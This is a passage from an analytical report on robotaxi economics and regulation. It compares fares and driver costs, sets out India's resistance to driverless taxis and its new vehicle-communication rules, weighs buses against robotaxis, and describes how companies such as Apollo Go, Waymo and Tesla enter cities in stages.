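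San Francisco is more favourable. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, put Waymo's fares at $1.36 to $1.43 a mile in May 2026. At $1.40, a 5 km trip brings in $4.35, and 28 trips a day bring in about $120. A minimum-wage driver would cost $230 for twelve hours. If those fares apply in San Francisco and include any fixed charge, a taxi company that paid its drivers the minimum wage could not match them. Waymo may still not be profitable, because its costs per car may be far above Pony.ai's.

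### India's refusal and its new rules

Nitin Gadkari, India's transport minister, has repeatedly said he will not allow driverless cars because they would displace 7 to 8 million drivers, according to Krishna. That many jobs could plausibly be at risk in the long term, but early fleets would threaten far fewer. Pony.ai had 1,975 robotaxis at the end of June 2026, according to AutoTechInsight (2026). If India allowed 10,000 and each replaced two drivers, 20,000 people would lose work, or about 0.3% of the total Gadkari cites. A cap on fleet size would protect most drivers while letting the government learn how the cars perform, but it would do little for drivers in one or two cities if companies put all their cars there.

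Indian law is a separate obstacle, because the Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 requires anyone who drives on a public road to hold a licence and has no procedure for approving a taxi without a driver. In 2019 Parliament allowed the central government to exempt certain types of vehicles from the Act to promote innovation and research. The government could therefore try to arrange a robotaxi trial without waiting for a new law, though a permanent commercial service would probably need new legislation.

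India's government has been more welcoming to the components of self-driving cars. In June 2026 it removed the licence requirement for car radar between 77 and 81 GHz, which carmakers use for emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. Autocar India says this brings the country into line with the United States and Europe, so manufacturers can sell the same equipment in India. A second notice freed the 5.9 GHz band, which cars can use to exchange messages with each other and roadside equipment. Business Today's *Govt wants smarter, safer roads and connected vehicles* (2026) also covers this change.

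In August the transport ministry went further and published a draft rule that would require vehicles to communicate with each other. Carmakers would have to meet a new standard, AIS-230, in stages from 2027, with all vehicles complying by October 2028, according to The Week's *Forget E20, Gadkari now wants cars that talk to each other* (2026).

Such messages could warn a self-driving car about a motorbike hidden behind a bus. They would be less useful for squeezing past the motorbike, because ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres and a typical motorbike in the Chennai recordings is 0.73 m wide. The messages also can't show whether a rider intends to yield, and pedestrians and cows don't send them.

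None of these changes allows a taxi to run without a driver, and Gadkari is still promoting work for human drivers. In November 2026 he urged states to let people carry passengers on private motorcycles through ride-hailing apps, which he said would create jobs. Only Rajasthan had fully adopted the national guidelines, according to The New Indian Express' *Gadkari presses states to legalise app-based rides on private motorcycles* (2026). In early December, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) credited his changes to app-based taxi law with opening the way for 40 million gig jobs. Given that record, he has little reason to welcome robotaxis, even if the software improves.

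### Cheaper cars or better buses

Arsen Tomsky, the founder of the ride-hailing company inDrive, thinks emerging markets could get affordable robotaxis sooner than many people expect. He told Cullen (2026), in *The Robotaxi Future Won't Be Decided in Silicon Valley*, that a model built for San Francisco or Dubai won't automatically work in Lagos or Manila. He thinks those cities need cars that are cheaper, tougher and easier to repair. He also expects cars there to meet more unusual and complicated situations, so the methods that Waymo and Tesla needed millions of miles to develop may not be enough.

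Tomsky has a business interest in this argument, because his company operates in 48 countries, mostly in emerging markets, and plans to develop an open platform for self-driving vehicles there. He is right that price matters, as the Bengaluru example shows. But he gives no price for such a car and no evidence that one can drive in informal traffic.

He suggests that drivers who lose their jobs could own and manage small fleets of robotaxis. A driver on 25,000 rupees a month earns about $3,300 a year, roughly a fifth of what it costs to run one robotaxi for a year in Guangzhou. Few drivers could buy even one car without a large loan, and a long suspension like Wuhan's could ruin them. There would also be fewer jobs than before, because one person would look after several cars.

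Remote assistance would also reduce the saving. If each agent earned as much as a driver and could look after only five cars, as in the earlier example of informal traffic, a fifth of the wages saved would go to remote agents.

There is also a case for spending the money on buses and trains instead. A taxi covers about 8 m² of road and often carries one passenger. A 12 m bus covers about 30 m², or 0.6 m² per person with 50 aboard. Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, for 2 km out of every 7 in the example above. A large fleet could therefore slow traffic in a crowded city even if every car drove perfectly.

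The other alternative to robotaxis is to keep existing drivers and add automatic emergency braking to their vehicles. These drivers already know how to negotiate with other road users, and the braking could prevent some of their crashes without putting them out of work. India's present policy is close to this. It makes sense while drivers' wages are low, although it leaves most of the driving to people who get tired, drink or speed. Buses and robotaxis can also complement each other, since a robotaxi can serve a quiet suburb at 2 a.m., when a bus would run almost empty.

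### Entering a city in steps

Companies rarely open a whole city at once. Apollo Go's first driverless service in Wuhan ran in the daytime over 13 km². Its service area in the city peaked at 3,000 km², according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

After the stoppage in March 2026, Apollo Go began to return in early August, reopening in outlying parts of the city, including the development zone where it had started. Industry analysts quoted by FintecDaily said these areas avoided the busiest shopping districts and main roads. Riders in the development zone could get a car, but some in Caidian district placed orders and waited a long time without being assigned one. The company had not explained what caused the stoppage or what it had fixed.

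In June 2022 California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at night, and in August 2023 it allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge at any hour. Two months later the state suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit. General Motors closed the service the following year.

Companies can also begin with a few passengers or a single useful route. Waymo invited its first riders in San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14*, 2026) and opened to everyone there six weeks later. In Las Vegas, it connected its 62 km² service area to the airport in October, according to Waymo (2026). An airport route has steady demand and known stopping places, so a company can prepare for it thoroughly.

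A large service area can exaggerate a company's progress. Tesla expanded its Austin zone from about 50 to 635 km² in nearly a year, but it had only about 44 cars there, or one for every 14 km². Electrek also reports that most of Tesla's rides still had a safety driver and that passengers waited more than 15 minutes on average, compared with 5.7 minutes for Waymo.

Delivery vehicles allow an even smaller first step because they can be narrow and light. A 1 m wide vehicle in the middle of a 3 m gap has 1 m of clearance on each side, compared with 55 cm for the car in the earlier clearance budget. If it weighs 300 kg, it has 600 joules of kinetic energy at 2 m/s, less than a sixth of that of a two-tonne car at the same speed. It also has no passengers who would mind waiting. Such vehicles could record local riders for a later robotaxi, but riders may treat a small box differently from a car.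 In India they would also compete with low-paid delivery riders.

A company entering Bengaluru could start on a private site, move to a technology park and then add the airport road at night, if the government allowed it. Each stage would test sensing, maps and support staff at fairly low risk. But success on the airport road at 3 a.m. would be weak evidence that the cars could handle a market street at 6 p.m. The most useful next step would be a short daytime route through one busy junction, with a safety driver aboard. The company may have little financial reason to take that step if the easier routes are already profitable.
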